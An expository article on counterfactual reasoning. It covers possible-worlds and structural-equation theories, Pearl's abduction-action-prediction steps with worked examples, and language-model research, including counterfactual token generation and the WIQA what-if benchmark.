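# Counterfactual reasoning in language models: definitions, what-if questions and counterfactual story rewriting

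## What a counterfactual question asks

Counterfactual reasoning is working out what would have happened if some fact had been different. A doctor does it when she wonders whether a patient who got better on a drug would have got better without it, and a court does it when it considers whether a crash would have happened if the driver had braked. Researchers test language models on it, for example by describing a process and asking how some change would affect its outcome, or by altering one event in a story and asking for a new ending. To mark the answers, they need an account of what makes an answer correct. Philosophers developed one around 1970 using possible worlds, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later developed another using equations.

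### Two kinds of "if"

Here are two sentences about the shooting of President Kennedy in 1963:

- If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have.

Anyone who knows that somebody shot Kennedy will accept the sentence "If Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did." The sentence "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is true only if there was something like a second gunman ready to shoot, so a person who thinks that Oswald acted alone will reject it. The first sentence is an indicative conditional and the second is a subjunctive conditional, which many philosophers also call a counterfactual. The if-clause of a conditional is its antecedent, and the main clause is its consequent.

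Khoo (2015), in *On Indicative and Subjunctive Conditionals*, gives the pair in this wording and credits it, as is usual, to the philosopher Ernest Adams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Adams's own 1970 pair was slightly different, with Kennedy being alive today as the consequent. Adams did not think conditionals could be true or false, so he held only that the subjunctive version was justified and the indicative one was not.

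The two sentences differ in which facts the reader keeps fixed. With the indicative, the reader keeps Kennedy's death and revises who caused it. With the subjunctive, the reader goes back to Dallas, removes Oswald's shot and works out what would have followed, including whether Kennedy would have died. Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues write these as two different calculations in *CoBe*, a test of how language models edit text. The indicative calculation is restricted to cases where Oswald does not shoot and Kennedy dies, so the killer is someone else. The counterfactual calculation starts from what happened (Oswald shot, nobody else did, Kennedy died) and adds an outside intervention that stops Oswald, with the result that Kennedy lives.

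The word "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, since a subjunctive antecedent can turn out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who says that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now. The doctor is arguing that Jones did take arsenic. Most of the theory, though, is about false antecedents.

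### The closest possible world

A false antecedent describes something that never happened, so nobody can check a counterfactual just by looking. Nelson Goodman set out the difficulty in 1947. Suppose that nobody ever struck a certain match. It seems true that the match would have lit if someone had struck it, but only assuming that the room had oxygen in it, that the match was dry, and so on. Some actual facts therefore carry over into the imagined case, but others cannot, such as the fact that the match never lit. If we define the facts to keep as those that would still have held if someone had struck the match, we explain one counterfactual by means of another.

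Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, began with how a person decides whether to believe a conditional. The person adds the antecedent to their beliefs as a supposition, adjusts whatever conflicts with it, and considers whether the consequent is then true. To define when a conditional is true, rather than when someone should believe it, he replaced the stock of beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things might have been. "If A, then B" is true when B is true in the world where A holds and which otherwise differs minimally from the actual one. Formally, a selection function f takes an antecedent A and a starting world w and returns a world f(A, w). The conditional is true at w exactly when B is true at f(A, w). A must be true in the world the function returns, and if A is already true at w, that world must be w itself.

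The best-known version of the idea is in the philosopher David Lewis's *Counterfactuals*, which opens with the sentence "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". He takes this to be about states of affairs where kangaroos have no tails and which otherwise resemble ours as much as that allows. On his rule, a counterfactual is true if some world where both antecedent and consequent hold is closer to ours than any world where the antecedent holds and the consequent fails. The rule does not assume that there is always a single closest world, which matters when worlds tie. If nobody flips a fair coin, the worlds where it is flipped and lands heads are presumably as close to ours as those where it lands tails, so the rule makes neither "it would have landed heads" nor "it would have landed tails" true.

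Both versions explain why adding detail to the antecedent can reverse the verdict. In the nearest worlds where someone strikes the match, oxygen is present and the match lights. Worlds where someone strikes it in a room without oxygen are further away, and in those the match doesn't light.

Possible-worlds accounts also explain why a good answer to a what-if question changes as little as possible. In some possible worlds, someone strikes the match and the oxygen vanishes at that moment, but the question gives no reason to consider those worlds. Stalnaker allowed no differences from the actual world except those that the antecedent requires, "implicitly or explicitly". The implicit differences include the consequences of the change.

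The similarity between two worlds depends on more than the total number of differences between them. Kit Fine raised this problem for similarity-based theories in 1975. Suppose President Nixon had a working button that would launch a nuclear attack, and never pressed it. If he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and the wire fails is far more like ours than a world in ruins, so a theory based on similarity seems to predict that there would have been no war.

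Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied by comparing the candidate worlds in detail. In one of them everything matches our world until shortly before the button-press. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, which is a tiny breach of our laws of nature (Lewis calls it a miracle), and from there events take their lawful course to war. In another there is a second tiny miracle, and the signal dies on its way to the rockets. This second world stays roughly like ours, but only roughly, since there are fingerprints on the button, a click on the tape and a very slightly warmer wire. Lewis concluded that closeness must follow a ranking:

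1. Avoid big, widespread violations of law.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches our world exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance, even in matters that people care about greatly.

The world with the war is closer to the actual world, because the one without it needs an extra miracle and even then matches the actual world only approximately. So the departure from the actual world should be small where it begins, but its consequences can be as large as the laws of nature make them.

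Sidney Morgenbesser described a case that is hard for this ranking to handle. You decline to bet on a coin, the coin comes up heads, and a friend tells you that if you had bet heads you would have won. That sounds true, but it is true only if the coin still lands heads in the imagined case, and the fourth rule gives little or no weight to later particular facts like this one. Lewis admitted that he did not know why such cases come out differently from others. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues from the physics of irreversible processes that in many ordinary cases the analysis fails to make later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse, as Lewis wanted. A more general worry is that Lewis said we should use the counterfactuals we already accept to find the right kind of similarity, and not the other way round. That is a reasonable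 way to do philosophy, but it means the theory offers little help to someone who does not yet know whether a counterfactual is true.

### Equations in place of similarity

Pearl's approach asks for a causal model of the situation at the start, and then computes the answer. A structural causal model, as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, has four parts:

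- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model and which usually go unobserved;
- the variables V that the model explains;
- one function for each variable in V, which gives its value from its direct causes and its background factors;
- a probability distribution over U.

Once the background variables have values, the functions determine all the other variables. In many applications, the background variables represent an individual case, such as a particular patient or customer, including all of its unmeasured characteristics.

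An intervention, written do(X = x), sets one variable from outside the model. It replaces the equation that normally determines X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. *Causal, Casual and Curious* describes this as "mini-surgery" and identifies it with Lewis's little miracle. The two are similar, but Pearl's version does not require us to compare possible worlds. The change spreads through the equations only to variables downstream of X, meaning those that X causally affects.

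This resolves Morgenbesser's coin. If the bet doesn't affect the toss, the toss is not downstream of it, so the coin still lands heads and you win. If the bet did affect the toss, for example because the croupier throws differently for gamblers, the model would need an arrow from the bet to the toss, and the answer might change. The introductory essay *What is a Counterfactual* makes the same point about dice, where the answer depends on whether replaying the game would give the same roll or a new one.

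The structural-equation method requires someone to supply the equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute over whether anyone can say what a structural equation means without using counterfactuals. If no one can, Goodman's circle returns. Most versions of the method also handle only simple antecedents, such as "X had been 0 and Z had been 1", and how to treat more complex ones is still an open problem. The method appeals to test-makers because two people who accept the same equations, and the same probabilities for the background, will get the same answer.

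### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate them with everyday medicine:

| Level | Activity | Typical question | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What does a symptom tell us about the disease? | P(y given x) |
| Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? | P(y given do(x)) |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | P(y had X been x, given that X was x′ and Y was y′) |

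Questions about association can be answered using only records of which things occur together. Questions about intervention concern what an action would do, and a randomised trial can answer them. A counterfactual question is about a case that has already happened. If someone took aspirin for a headache, answering it means comparing what happened to that headache with what would have happened to it without the aspirin, and nobody can observe both.

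Pearl's procedure for the counterfactual level has three steps. The first, abduction, updates the probabilities of the background factors using what actually happened. The second, action, changes the model by setting a variable to its hypothetical value and removing the influence of its usual causes. The third, prediction, runs the altered model with the updated probabilities to get the result.

### Three answers about the same patients

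Suppose a disease with three groups of patients. Half recover only if they get a treatment, 30% recover whatever happens, and 20% never recover. Doctors cannot see the groups directly, but their decisions are not independent of them either. They treat people in the first group with probability 0.5, in the second with probability 0.2 and in the third with probability 0.5. Out of 1,000 patients that gives:

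| Group | Patients | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover only if treated | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Always recover | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| Never recover | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 410 | 590 |

This example can be written as a structural causal model with two equations. In the first, treatment depends on the patient's group, which is a background factor, and on whatever else influences the doctor. In the second, recovery depends on the group and on treatment.

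*How often do untreated patients recover?* is an associational question, and the records are enough to answer it. Of the 590 untreated patients, the 240 who always recover did so, a rate of 0.41.

*How often would patients recover if nobody got the treatment?* This question is about an intervention, so we remove the equation for treatment and set treatment to "no" for all 1,000 patients. Only the 300 who always recover would then recover, a rate of 0.30. The figure from the records was higher because doctors treat only one in five of the people who would recover anyway, so these people are overrepresented among the untreated.

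*This patient had the treatment and recovered. What is the chance that she would have recovered without it?* Now all three steps come in.

1. Abduction. She cannot belong to the group that never recovers. There are 310 treated patients who recovered, of whom 250 needed the treatment and 60 did not. Her chance of belonging to the group that always recovers is therefore 60/310, or 0.19, where before anyone knew anything about her it was 0.30.
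2. Action. Replace the treatment equation with "no treatment".
3. Prediction. Without treatment she recovers only if she belongs to the group that always recovers. The answer is 0.19.

The action and prediction steps are the same here as in the question about treating nobody. The difference between 0.30 and 0.19 comes entirely from abduction, which uses what happened to this patient to learn something about her. Someone who skips abduction gets 0.30, which is the right answer for patients in general if nobody were treated. Someone who looks up what happens to untreated people gets 0.41, which is the right answer for that group.

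The 0.19 also depends on the hidden make-up of the population, which no amount of data would have revealed. A second population could have the same 590 untreated patients, but 410 treated patients made up of 310 who recover only if treated, 40 who never recover, and 60 whom treatment harms, who recover only if untreated. The hospital's records would look exactly the same, with 310 recoveries among the treated and 240 among the untreated. A trial that treated nobody would still find 300 recoveries, from the 240 people who always recover and the 60 whom treatment harms. A trial that treated everybody would still find 800. But in this second population, the chance that a treated patient who recovered would have recovered without treatment is 0 instead of 0.19.

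Records and trials together put the answer between 0 and 0.19. Fixing it at 0.19 requires the assumption that treatment harms nobody. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that, for almost all structural causal models (in a precise mathematical sense of "almost all"), data from one level do not determine the answers to questions at higher levels. Any person or program that answers a counterfactual question has to draw on some knowledge or assumption about mechanisms.

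### Reasoning back to the causes

The last way of reading a counterfactual can give different answers from all of those above. Lewis borrows a story about Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after such a quarrel. So if he asked today, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would be his usual generous self and would help.

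The second half of the story backtracks, which means it explains a counterfactual change by altering its earlier causes instead of holding them fixed. Lewis accepted this in some settings, because he thought that counterfactuals are vague and that context settles how to interpret them. Under what he called the standard resolution, the past stays as it was, and Jim somehow overcomes his pride and asks in spite of the quarrel. A conversation can lead people to backtrack for a while, especially if someone argues for it, but they return to the standard resolution when the need has passed. Backtracking also affects grammar, as "there would have to have been" comes more naturally with it than "there would have been".

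Lewis made the fixed past standard because most counterfactuals would otherwise be useless. If the laws of nature are deterministic and can never be broken, a world that differs from ours today must also differ at every earlier time, and nobody knows enough to say what such a world would be like. Lewis therefore allows small miracles, which let a world diverge from ours without changing its whole past.

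In Pearl's account, surgery also rules out reasoning back from the supposition to its causes. Once the equation for X is removed, the value of X carries no information about whatever used to determine it. Doctors in the example above tend not to treat people who will recover anyway, so learning that a patient went untreated is ordinarily some evidence that she will recover anyway. Setting treatment to "no" by intervention cuts that link, so we learn nothing about her from it. The word "abduction" can cause confusion here because Pearl's first step also reasons from effects to causes, but it starts from what actually happened rather than from the supposition.

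Other writers want to let backtracking in. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, gave it a formal treatment inside structural causal models, partly because there is evidence that people do sometimes reason this way. Their example has three equations:

X = U₁  
Y = X + U₂  
Z = X + Y + U₃

Suppose the observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. Abduction gives U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? With surgery on Y, X stays at 1 and Z is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. With backtracking, the equation for Y still holds, so X or U₂ must have been different. If only U₂ changed, Z is again 3. If only X changed, X must have been 2 and Z is 4. If X and U₂ share the change equally, Z is 3.5. The equations alone don't determine which of these changes to assume, so backtracking also needs a probability distribution over how far the background may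 drift from its actual values. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) likewise describes interventional counterfactuals as changing the equations and backtracking ones as changing the background.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues do not offer backtracking as a replacement for Pearl's method. It suits diagnosis, where an engineer asks what would have had to be different earlier for a faulty reading to have been healthy. It is a poor guide to whether a treatment caused a recovery, as the patient example shows. If the background can change without limit, nothing learned about this particular patient is kept, and the chance that she would have recovered untreated goes back up to 0.41, the recovery rate among untreated patients in the hospital's records.

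## What "counterfactual reasoning" means in language-model research

Papers on language models use the phrase "counterfactual reasoning" for at least five tasks. Most of these tasks do not require all three of Pearl's steps (abduction, action and prediction).

| Task | Example | Are all three steps needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how a change affects a described process | Wind makes waves, and waves wear down rocks. Would a storm mean more erosion? | No |
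| Revise a course of events after one event changes | Pierre dressed up as a vampire and bought a black cape. What if he had gone as a werewolf? | In principle |
| Reason from a premise that is false in the real world | If fish lived in trees, where would you look for a trout? | No |
| Compute an answer from stated causal rules | A machine adds a secret number to whatever you type. You typed 1 and it showed 5. What if you had typed 3? | Yes, if something relevant is hidden |
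| Edit a text slightly so that a classifier's label flips | A film review's "3 stars out of 10" becomes "8 stars out of 10". | No |

The erosion question comes from the benchmark that Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues introduced in *WIQA* (2019). Its texts describe how a process works in general, so they give no particular outcome on which to base abduction.

Pierre's costume is from *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (2019), where Qin, Bosselut and colleagues introduced the TimeTravel benchmark. They treat the changed sentence as an intervention in the story. The story's original outcome can also reveal hidden facts. In another of their examples, a father buys lettered blocks to develop his daughter's scientific mind, and she makes words with them instead of structures. In the counterfactual version, he can't afford blocks and makes some himself, and she still makes words.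 The original ending is the only reason to expect that. A writer might infer from it that the girl likes words, which would be abduction. But copying the old sentence would give the same result, so a good ending is weak evidence that the writer inferred anything.

False-premise questions usually don't include an outcome. The reader accepts the premise and reasons forward from it, and the hard part is setting aside common knowledge that contradicts the premise.

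The number machine question does need all three steps: inferring that the secret number is 4, changing the input to 3, and calculating that the machine would have shown 7. If the question had given the secret number, answering it would have taken only ordinary addition. Benchmarks such as CLadder and CounterBench use questions based on stated causal rules, and whether a question needs abduction depends on what it leaves unstated.

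Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, argue that many tests contain no hidden information and so measure only reasoning about interventions. They wrote short computer programs to separate this from counterfactual reasoning. One program draws a hidden whole number r from 2 to 8. If the input x is above 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. A counterfactual question could be what an input of 20 would have returned, with the same r, if an input of 10 returned −4. The −4 shows that r was 6, so the answer is 120. Someone who ignored the −4 could only narrow the answer to 22, 23, 24, 100, 120, 140 or 160.

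The interventional version of each question used the same program but revealed r. Accuracy was 25–40% lower when r was hidden, even for strong models such as o4-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, and the models' written reasoning consistently contained errors at the abduction step. These results are for 2025 models, but the paired design remains useful because the two versions differ only in whether they require abduction.

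### Edits that flip a label

Vashishtha and colleagues acknowledge that many of the papers they criticise were meant to study robustness or bias, not counterfactuals in the causal sense. Much of the work on label-flipping edits is like this. A classifier, which sorts texts into categories such as positive and negative film reviews, can learn to rely on features that merely happen to go with a label. If most of the horror films in its training data got bad reviews, it may treat the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review.

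Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited copies of the training texts, with the labels changed to match. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to revise each of 2,500 film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports movie to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Both versions describe a sports movie, so the genre no longer predicts the label across the pair.

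A neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of revised ones. After training on both kinds, it classified 81.7% of the original reviews and 92.0% of the revised ones correctly.

How well the method works depends on the edits. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) traces some of its failures to workers who change only a few of the features that matter, for example because they rely on simple patterns. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, warns that edited texts can introduce new misleading patterns. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) moves away from both minimal edits and editing by hand.

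Similar edits can explain a classifier's decision. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes a counterfactual explanation as an input very similar to the original that leads to a very different output. The difference between the two inputs points to something that mattered for the decision.

If the classifier is deterministic, none of this needs abduction, since anyone can run the edited text through it and see the label. Finding the edit is closer to backtracking, because one starts with the desired label and searches for a text that would produce it. Abduction would matter if the question were what the reviewer would have written if they had liked the film, because the answer depends on their tastes and habits, which the original review partly reveals.

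### Counterfactuals about the model's own output

Other researchers study what a language model itself would have written if something had been different. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities.

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that gives its favourite colour as blue, the colour of the sea, and consider what it would have generated next if it had picked purple. Replacing "blue" with "purple" and letting the model continue doesn't isolate the effect of the new word, because the sampler also makes new random draws. The model might go on to thank the user for asking, for example, but it might do that even if "blue" stayed in place. Chatzi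 and colleagues therefore keep the random draws the same, and in their illustration the model then describes purple as the colour of lavender.

To do this they write the sampler as a structural equation:

next token = the token t with the largest value of log P(t) + U(t)

P(t) is the probability that the network gives to token t, and U(t) is random noise drawn separately for each token from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. With this kind of noise, the chance of choosing token t is exactly P(t). This is known as the Gumbel-max trick. Once the noise is fixed, the network's probabilities fully determine which token is chosen.

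Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, and the noise is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. The network originally gives A a probability of 0.6. The other two rows show what happens if a change earlier in the text alters the probabilities while the noise stays the same.

| P(A), P(B) | Total for A | Total for B | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 (original) | −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42 | A |
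| 0.7, 0.3 | −0.36 + 0.2 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.5 = −0.70 | A |
| 0.5, 0.5 | −0.69 + 0.2 = −0.49 | −0.69 + 0.5 = −0.19 | B |

In the second row, resampling would choose B three times in ten, even though the change made B less likely. This cannot happen with fixed noise, because another token can replace the original only if its probability has grown by a larger factor, or shrunk by a smaller one, than the original token's. This property is called counterfactual stability.

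In Pearl's terms, the noise is the background. Chatzi and colleagues save the random number generator's state at every step, so they can recover the noise exactly instead of inferring it. They then change a token (action) and regenerate the tokens after it with the same noise (prediction).

They tried this on a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and ends up full of regret. When they changed her name to Maeve and resampled, the plot diverged within a few words. With fixed noise, the story stayed the same for several more sentences, but then Maeve wished for her lost love to return and got a happy ending. The name evidently affected the model's probabilities. In a larger test, they replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 chat prompts, using two models with about eight billion parameters each. The regenerated text was closer to the original with fixed noise than with resampling.

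The method can also reveal bias. Chatzi and colleagues had a model invent census records and then changed each person's sex. Most of the men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most of the women's stayed the same or rose. Median income was the same for both sexes in the original records, so comparing medians would not have revealed the effect.

Often nobody has recorded the noise. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) developed a way to infer it from a finished text, which is abduction in the full sense. They drew noise at random under the condition that each observed token must be the one chosen, then replayed that noise through an altered model to see what else the alteration had changed. One alteration was meant to change only the Louvre's location in the model's knowledge, from Paris to Rome. In one original text, Bernard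 le Gendre established the museum in Paris in 1308, while in the counterfactual, Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. The Louvre was still in Paris in 45.4% of the counterfactual texts about it.

Later work used the same construction to compare models. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave each model the same random noise so that chance would not favor any of them. On standard benchmarks, they needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions as with separate noise for each model.

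McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, inferred noise from students' writing and replayed it while asking a model for a version that would earn a different score. A multiplier on the noise controls how closely the new version follows the student's own. On one set of essays by English learners, the method beat three others at both staying close to the original and hitting the requested score. On a set of reading summaries, a method that replaces selected words stayed closer to the original but was much worse at hitting the score. With any multiplier other than 1, the result is no longer strictly what the model would have written, because changing the noise changes the sampler, though this matters little to a teacher who wants a useful example.

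#### Does fixed noise keep the right things fixed?

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that fixed noise preserves tokens when it should preserve meaning. In their example, a model playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what the model would have done if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to face the animal. Fixed noise makes "2" more likely again, even though the original choice was cautious.

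Their alternative classifies each action by its meaning, such as cautious or brave, and carries that meaning over. They tested it on short biographies, using a model altered to write about women instead of men. The most likely profession differed from the original in 40% of cases with token-level noise and 4% with their method. This result is not surprising, because they had set their method to track profession. It is also not obvious that profession should stay fixed. If the model associates certain jobs with men, then gender affects the profession it generates, and holding profession steady would hide the bias that Chatzi and colleagues were looking for.

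Beckers makes the more basic objection that plain resampling was already a valid counterfactual. On his account, a language model is supposed to be truly random, and the noise is just one way of implementing that randomness. Every token depends on the whole prompt, he argues, so what followed the old prompt is no evidence of what would have followed a new one. Fixing the noise adds a preference for outputs close to the original. He thinks this is useful for some purposes and harmful for others, such as counterfactual explanations, which need outputs very different from the original.

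He also points out that if we do assume a hidden noise variable, a model's behaviour does not determine its counterfactuals. Take a model that answers "yes" half the time to each of two prompts. It might flip a coin and answer "yes" to both prompts on heads, or answer "yes" to the first on heads and to the second on tails. Nobody could tell these two methods apart from the model's answers to single prompts. Yet if it has answered "yes" to the first prompt, its answer to the second would certainly have been "yes" with one method and "no" with the other.

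How much this matters depends on where the text came from. According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, uses the Gumbel-max method. If someone runs a model with that sampler and saves the noise, replaying that noise gives what the program would actually have produced. A student's essay has no such record, so the answer depends on treating the student as if they were a Gumbel-max sampler.

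In all of these studies, the researchers compute the counterfactual from outside the model. The model does not reason about what it might have written, so the results provide little evidence about whether it could answer a counterfactual question.

### What to look for in a model's answers

Pearl's three steps also suggest a test for models that do answer such questions. The test is not taken from any of the papers above. It has four parts, each of which follows from what the steps require:

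1. The answer changes what is downstream of the altered event, since that is what prediction works out. If Pierre goes as a werewolf, he has no use for the black cape.
2. It keeps everything else. Action alters one equation and leaves the others alone, and abduction carries over whatever the outcome revealed. Pierre still loves Halloween, and the machine still adds 4.
3. It does both of these even when stored knowledge points the other way, because prediction uses the causal model in the question. If a text describes a coast where storms wash in sand and protect the rocks, then more storms there mean less erosion.
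4. It stays the same when the wording changes but the question does not. The steps work on a causal model, an observation and a change, and rephrasing alters none of these.

A model can easily achieve any one of these without reasoning. Copying the original story keeps everything that should stay, writing a new one can change everything that should go, and always answering "no effect" is consistent. The second part also tests abduction only when the thing to be kept was hidden and the outcome revealed it. A benchmark without hidden factors therefore can't be used to detect a model that skips abduction.

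The fourth part needs careful rewording because a small change in grammar can change the question, as in the two Oswald sentences, or lead to backtracking. Tandon and colleagues measured a related kind of consistency across linked questions. If a model predicts that X increases Y and that Y increases Z, it should also predict that X increases Z.

A model could pass all four parts without carrying out Pearl's steps internally. With the number machine, it could add the input's increase of 2 to the 5 on the display and get 7, without working out that the secret number was 4. More questions about the same machine would not reveal which method the model used, because both methods always give the same answer. Researchers would have to examine the computation inside the network. A failure is also ambiguous, because the model might have misread the question or backtracked.

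## What-if questions about processes: the WIQA benchmark

WIQA is a benchmark of about 40,000 multiple-choice questions about processes such as beach erosion, pollination and volcanic eruptions. Each question comes with a short paragraph that describes a process step by step, and asks how one change would affect another. Earlier tests of this kind of text covered only the process as described. Tandon and colleagues built WIQA to test whether a model could also predict the effect of a perturbation, meaning a change that disturbs the process.

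### From paragraphs to signed arrows

The 379 paragraphs cover 122 topics and come from ProPara, an earlier dataset of process descriptions. The paragraph on erosion has five steps: wind creates waves, the waves wash onto beaches, they hit rocks, tiny parts of the rock break off, and the rocks become smaller.

Crowdworkers turned each paragraph into several influence graphs, which are diagrams of changes joined by arrows. An arrow marked + means the first change causes or increases the second, and an arrow marked − means the first prevents or reduces the second. The workers filled in a fixed template by answering five questions. In the first, they gave a change X and an intermediate effect Y that would speed up the outcome of the process. For erosion, X could be stronger wind and Y bigger waves. In the other four, they gave effects of the opposite of X, changes that would lead to the opposite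 of Y, and situations that might bring about X or its opposite. This produced 2,107 graphs, or between five and six per paragraph.

Each path along the arrows gives a question, and the answer is the product of the signs on the path. The number of hops is the number of arrows in the path. Tandon and colleagues give four example questions, all of which ask whether a change results in more erosion by the ocean. The answer is "correct" if the change results in more erosion and "opposite" if it results in less.

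| Change | Path to "more erosion" | Product | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The waves are bigger | bigger waves promote erosion (+) | + | Correct |
| There is a storm | storms strengthen the wind (+), stronger wind makes bigger waves (+), bigger waves promote erosion (+) | + | Correct |
| The wind isn't blowing | still air prevents bigger waves (−), bigger waves promote erosion (+) | − | Opposite |
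| More wildfires | none | none | No effect |

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "wiqa"*, which describes the downloadable version of WIQA, has an example about rabbits breeding. The change is that the female is sterile, and the effect in question is "LESS rabbits". Sterility prevents pregnancy (−), pregnancy leads to a litter (+), and a litter makes fewer rabbits less likely (−). The two minus signs cancel, so the product is +. The downloadable version replaces the labels "correct" and "opposite" with "more" and "less", so the right answer is that sterility leads to *more* of "LESS rabbits". Some mistakes on WIQA may come from confusing wording like this rather than from misunderstanding the process.

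The graphs record what crowdworkers found plausible, which is not always true. Tandon and colleagues reproduce one completed form in which a winter storm keeps the magma inside a volcano cool and so reduces eruptions.

Signs also leave out the size of an effect. If storms wore down the rocks but also washed in sand that protected them, one path from storms to erosion would be positive and another negative, and the graph could not show which was stronger. Rajagopal, Tandon and colleagues (2020) point out in *What-if I ask you to explain* that WIQA flattens cyclic processes into one-way sequences. They also assume that strengthening one step of a paragraph strengthens the later ones. This assumption suits erosion but would not suit a process with feedback, such as a thermostat, where more heat eventually turns the heating off.

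### Three kinds of question and two test sets

An in-paragraph question starts from a change to something the paragraph mentions, such as the wind. An out-of-paragraph question starts from something the paragraph doesn't mention, such as a storm, so the reader has to supply the link from general knowledge. In both cases, the effect is on something in the paragraph.

For the no-effect questions, Tandon and colleagues took an out-of-paragraph change from a different paragraph and asked about its effect on this one. For example, a question about the sea mentions wildfires. Occasionally the borrowed change did have an effect, so the "no effect" label was wrong.

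Five workers answered each question in WIQA's test set, and only the 88% of questions on which at least three agreed were kept. The training questions did not go through this check, so some of their "no effect" labels are probably still wrong. The dataset has 87 topics for training, 23 for development and 12 for testing, with no overlap, so a model cannot do well on the test just by memorising facts about its topics from the training questions.

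The original dataset has 40,695 questions, of which 3,993 are for testing. The downloadable version has 39,705, with equally many training and development questions but only 3,003 for testing. The dataset card gives no reason for the cut. Zheng and Kordjamshidi (2021), in *Relational Gating for "What If" Reasoning*, break down both test sets:

| | Original test set | Downloadable test set |
|---|---|---|
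| In-paragraph | 935 | 530 |
| Out-of-paragraph | 1,598 | 1,218 |
| No effect | 1,460 | 1,255 |
| Total | 3,993 | 3,003 |
| *Questions with an effect, by hops:* | | |
| 1 hop | 835 | 245 |
| 2 hops | 1,153 | 1,027 |
| 3 hops | 545 | 476 |

The smaller test set has 590 fewer one-hop questions, which tend to be the easiest of the questions with an effect. But it also has a larger share of no-effect questions (42%, up from 37%), and models do even better on those. Scores on the two sets are therefore not strictly comparable. The names are also confusing, because the dataset card calls the smaller version "V1", while Zheng and Kordjamshidi call its test set "V2".

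### The first results

The strongest model in 2019 was BERT, a language model Google had released in 2018. Tandon and colleagues trained it further on WIQA's training questions, then trained a second copy without the paragraphs. They also tried a simple rule that required no training and used a short list of positive words such as "more" and negative words such as "less". The rule answers "correct" if the change and the effect are both worded positively or both negatively, and "opposite" if one is positive and the other negative.

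| Accuracy (%) | In-paragraph | Out-of-paragraph | No effect | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "More goes with more" rule | 76.3 | 53.6 | 0.3 | 39.4 |
| BERT without the paragraph | 60.3 | 43.7 | 84.2 | 62.4 |
| BERT | 79.7 | 56.1 | 89.4 | 73.8 |
| People | | | | 96.3 |

The human figure comes from three people who each answered the same 100 questions. Those questions had already passed the agreement check, which will have removed many of the ambiguous ones.

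BERT scored only about three percentage points higher than the rule on both in-paragraph and out-of-paragraph questions. Across all questions with an effect, the rule got 62.0% right and BERT 64.8%. The comparison slightly favors the rule, which almost never answers "no effect" and so effectively chose between two options instead of three. Even so, a system can get three-quarters of the in-paragraph questions right without any knowledge of the process, so BERT's 79.7% on these questions is weak evidence of causal reasoning.

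The rule does well because the crowdworkers often used comparative language. In a sample of 200 changes, Tandon and colleagues found that about 65% used such language, including words like "more", "cooler" or "slower". The rule fails when a positive word describes something that works against the effect, such as heavier rain, which leads to fewer wildfires.

The copy of BERT that was not given the paragraphs still scored 62.4% overall. Since the test topics were not in its training questions, Tandon and colleagues concluded that BERT had picked up some knowledge of causes and effects before it was trained on WIQA. How much the paragraph helped depended on the topic. With the paragraph, accuracy rose from 42% to 67% on evaporation and from 62% to 76% on blood, stayed at 43% on solar eclipses, and fell from 66% to 64% on igneous rock.

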